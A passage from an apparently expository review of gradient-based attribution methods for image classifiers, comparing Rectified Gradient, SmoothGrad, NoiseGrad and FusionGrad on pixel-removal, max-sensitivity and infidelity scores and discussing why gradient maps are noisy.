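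The test of removing pixels and retraining was repeated on CIFAR-10, with the accuracies summarised in a score where lower is better. Rectified Gradient scored 0.539, SmoothGrad 0.554 and a random ranking 0.556. The difference was clearer when the highest-ranked pixels were kept and the rest removed. Rectified Gradient then scored 0.338, while SmoothGrad and the random ranking both scored 0.444.

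These results support using Rectified Gradient to find useful pixels, but they don't show that it makes gradients steady. Kim and colleagues measured how much neighbouring pixels differ within a map, not how much the map changes between nearly identical inputs with the same prediction. A threshold may even add instability, since a small change in the input can push a unit across it and switch that unit's entire contribution on or off.

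### Noise in the weights

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that keeps the input fixed and varies the model. The method multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1, computes the gradient of the altered network and averages the gradients over several such networks. FusionGrad also adds noise to the input, with each kind of noise at half its usual level.

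Bykov and colleagues increase the weight noise until accuracy has lost about 5% of its margin over chance. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, where chance is 10%, that means a drop to 86%. They found ten samples enough for each kind of noise, so FusionGrad needs up to 100 gradients.

Weight noise resembles input noise in the first layer, where multiplying a weight by 1.1 has the same effect on a unit as multiplying the pixel by 1.1. Bright pixels therefore get more noise than dark ones, and a pixel with value 0 gets none. Unlike input noise, weight noise adds sampling error even when the model is linear. For 3·x1 with weight noise of 0.2, ten samples give an attribution of 3 with a standard error of 0.19.

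The result describes a family of slightly degraded networks whose weights are centred on the original's. Bykov and colleagues justify this on Bayesian grounds, arguing that training data leave the weights uncertain and that each sample is another plausible model. They acknowledge that multiplying weights by random numbers only crudely approximates that uncertainty. Even a better approximation would show what similar models rely on, whereas a person affected by a decision usually wants to know about the one model that made it.

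The test images were handwritten digits placed over unrelated photographs, so only the digit was informative. The share of high attributions on the digit was 0.73 for the plain gradient, 0.83 for both SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, and 0.84 for FusionGrad. Max-sensitivity was 0.076 for the plain gradient, 0.059 for SmoothGrad, 0.022 for NoiseGrad and 0.015 for FusionGrad.

Satkiewicz and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where FusionGrad was less stable than SmoothGrad on ResNet-50, VGG11 and PVT. Its max-sensitivity on ResNet-50 was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for SmoothGrad. Its infidelity was somewhat lower on all three networks, but it took 5.7 seconds for ten images on ResNet-50, more than twice as long as SmoothGrad. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the two studies used different networks and settings, and Bykov and colleagues used absolute attributions. Sampling error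 is one possible cause, since a larger network has many more weights to disturb.

### What the results suggest about the cause of the noise

The success of adversarial training fits several explanations of noisy gradients. The training may reduce fluctuation, but it may also stop the network from relying on weakly informative features. Kim and colleagues suggest the second explanation, citing the cleaner maps of adversarially trained networks as support for their theory. Because training changes the whole function, a cleaner map afterwards does not show that the original map was wrong.

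Bykov and colleagues propose a different reason why noise helps. They observe that SmoothGrad's recommended noise width is large enough to push many images across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Averaging may therefore work by collecting gradients from the steep region around the boundary, which would make saturation the main problem. They chose NoiseGrad's noise level on this basis, but its good results only weakly support this explanation, because the same noise also switches ReLUs on and off and so smooths over the kinks.

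Softening only the backward pass is a cleaner test because it leaves the function and its outputs unchanged. On ResNet-50, it cut max-sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.12. Stability alone would prove little, since setting every gate to 0.5 would also give very steady maps. But infidelity also fell, from 83.3 to 6.0, so the softened explanation predicted changes in the output much better. These results suggest that hard gates are a major source of unstable gradients in convolutional networks.

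Hard gates cannot be the only source of the fluctuation, because PVT's gradient was just as unstable without them. SmoothGrad reduced PVT's max-sensitivity from 1.03 to 0.57. A mathematically smooth function can still have a gradient that changes quickly, as the sine ripple does. Softening the gates in such a network does not remove the fluctuation, but sampling around the input reduces it whatever its source.
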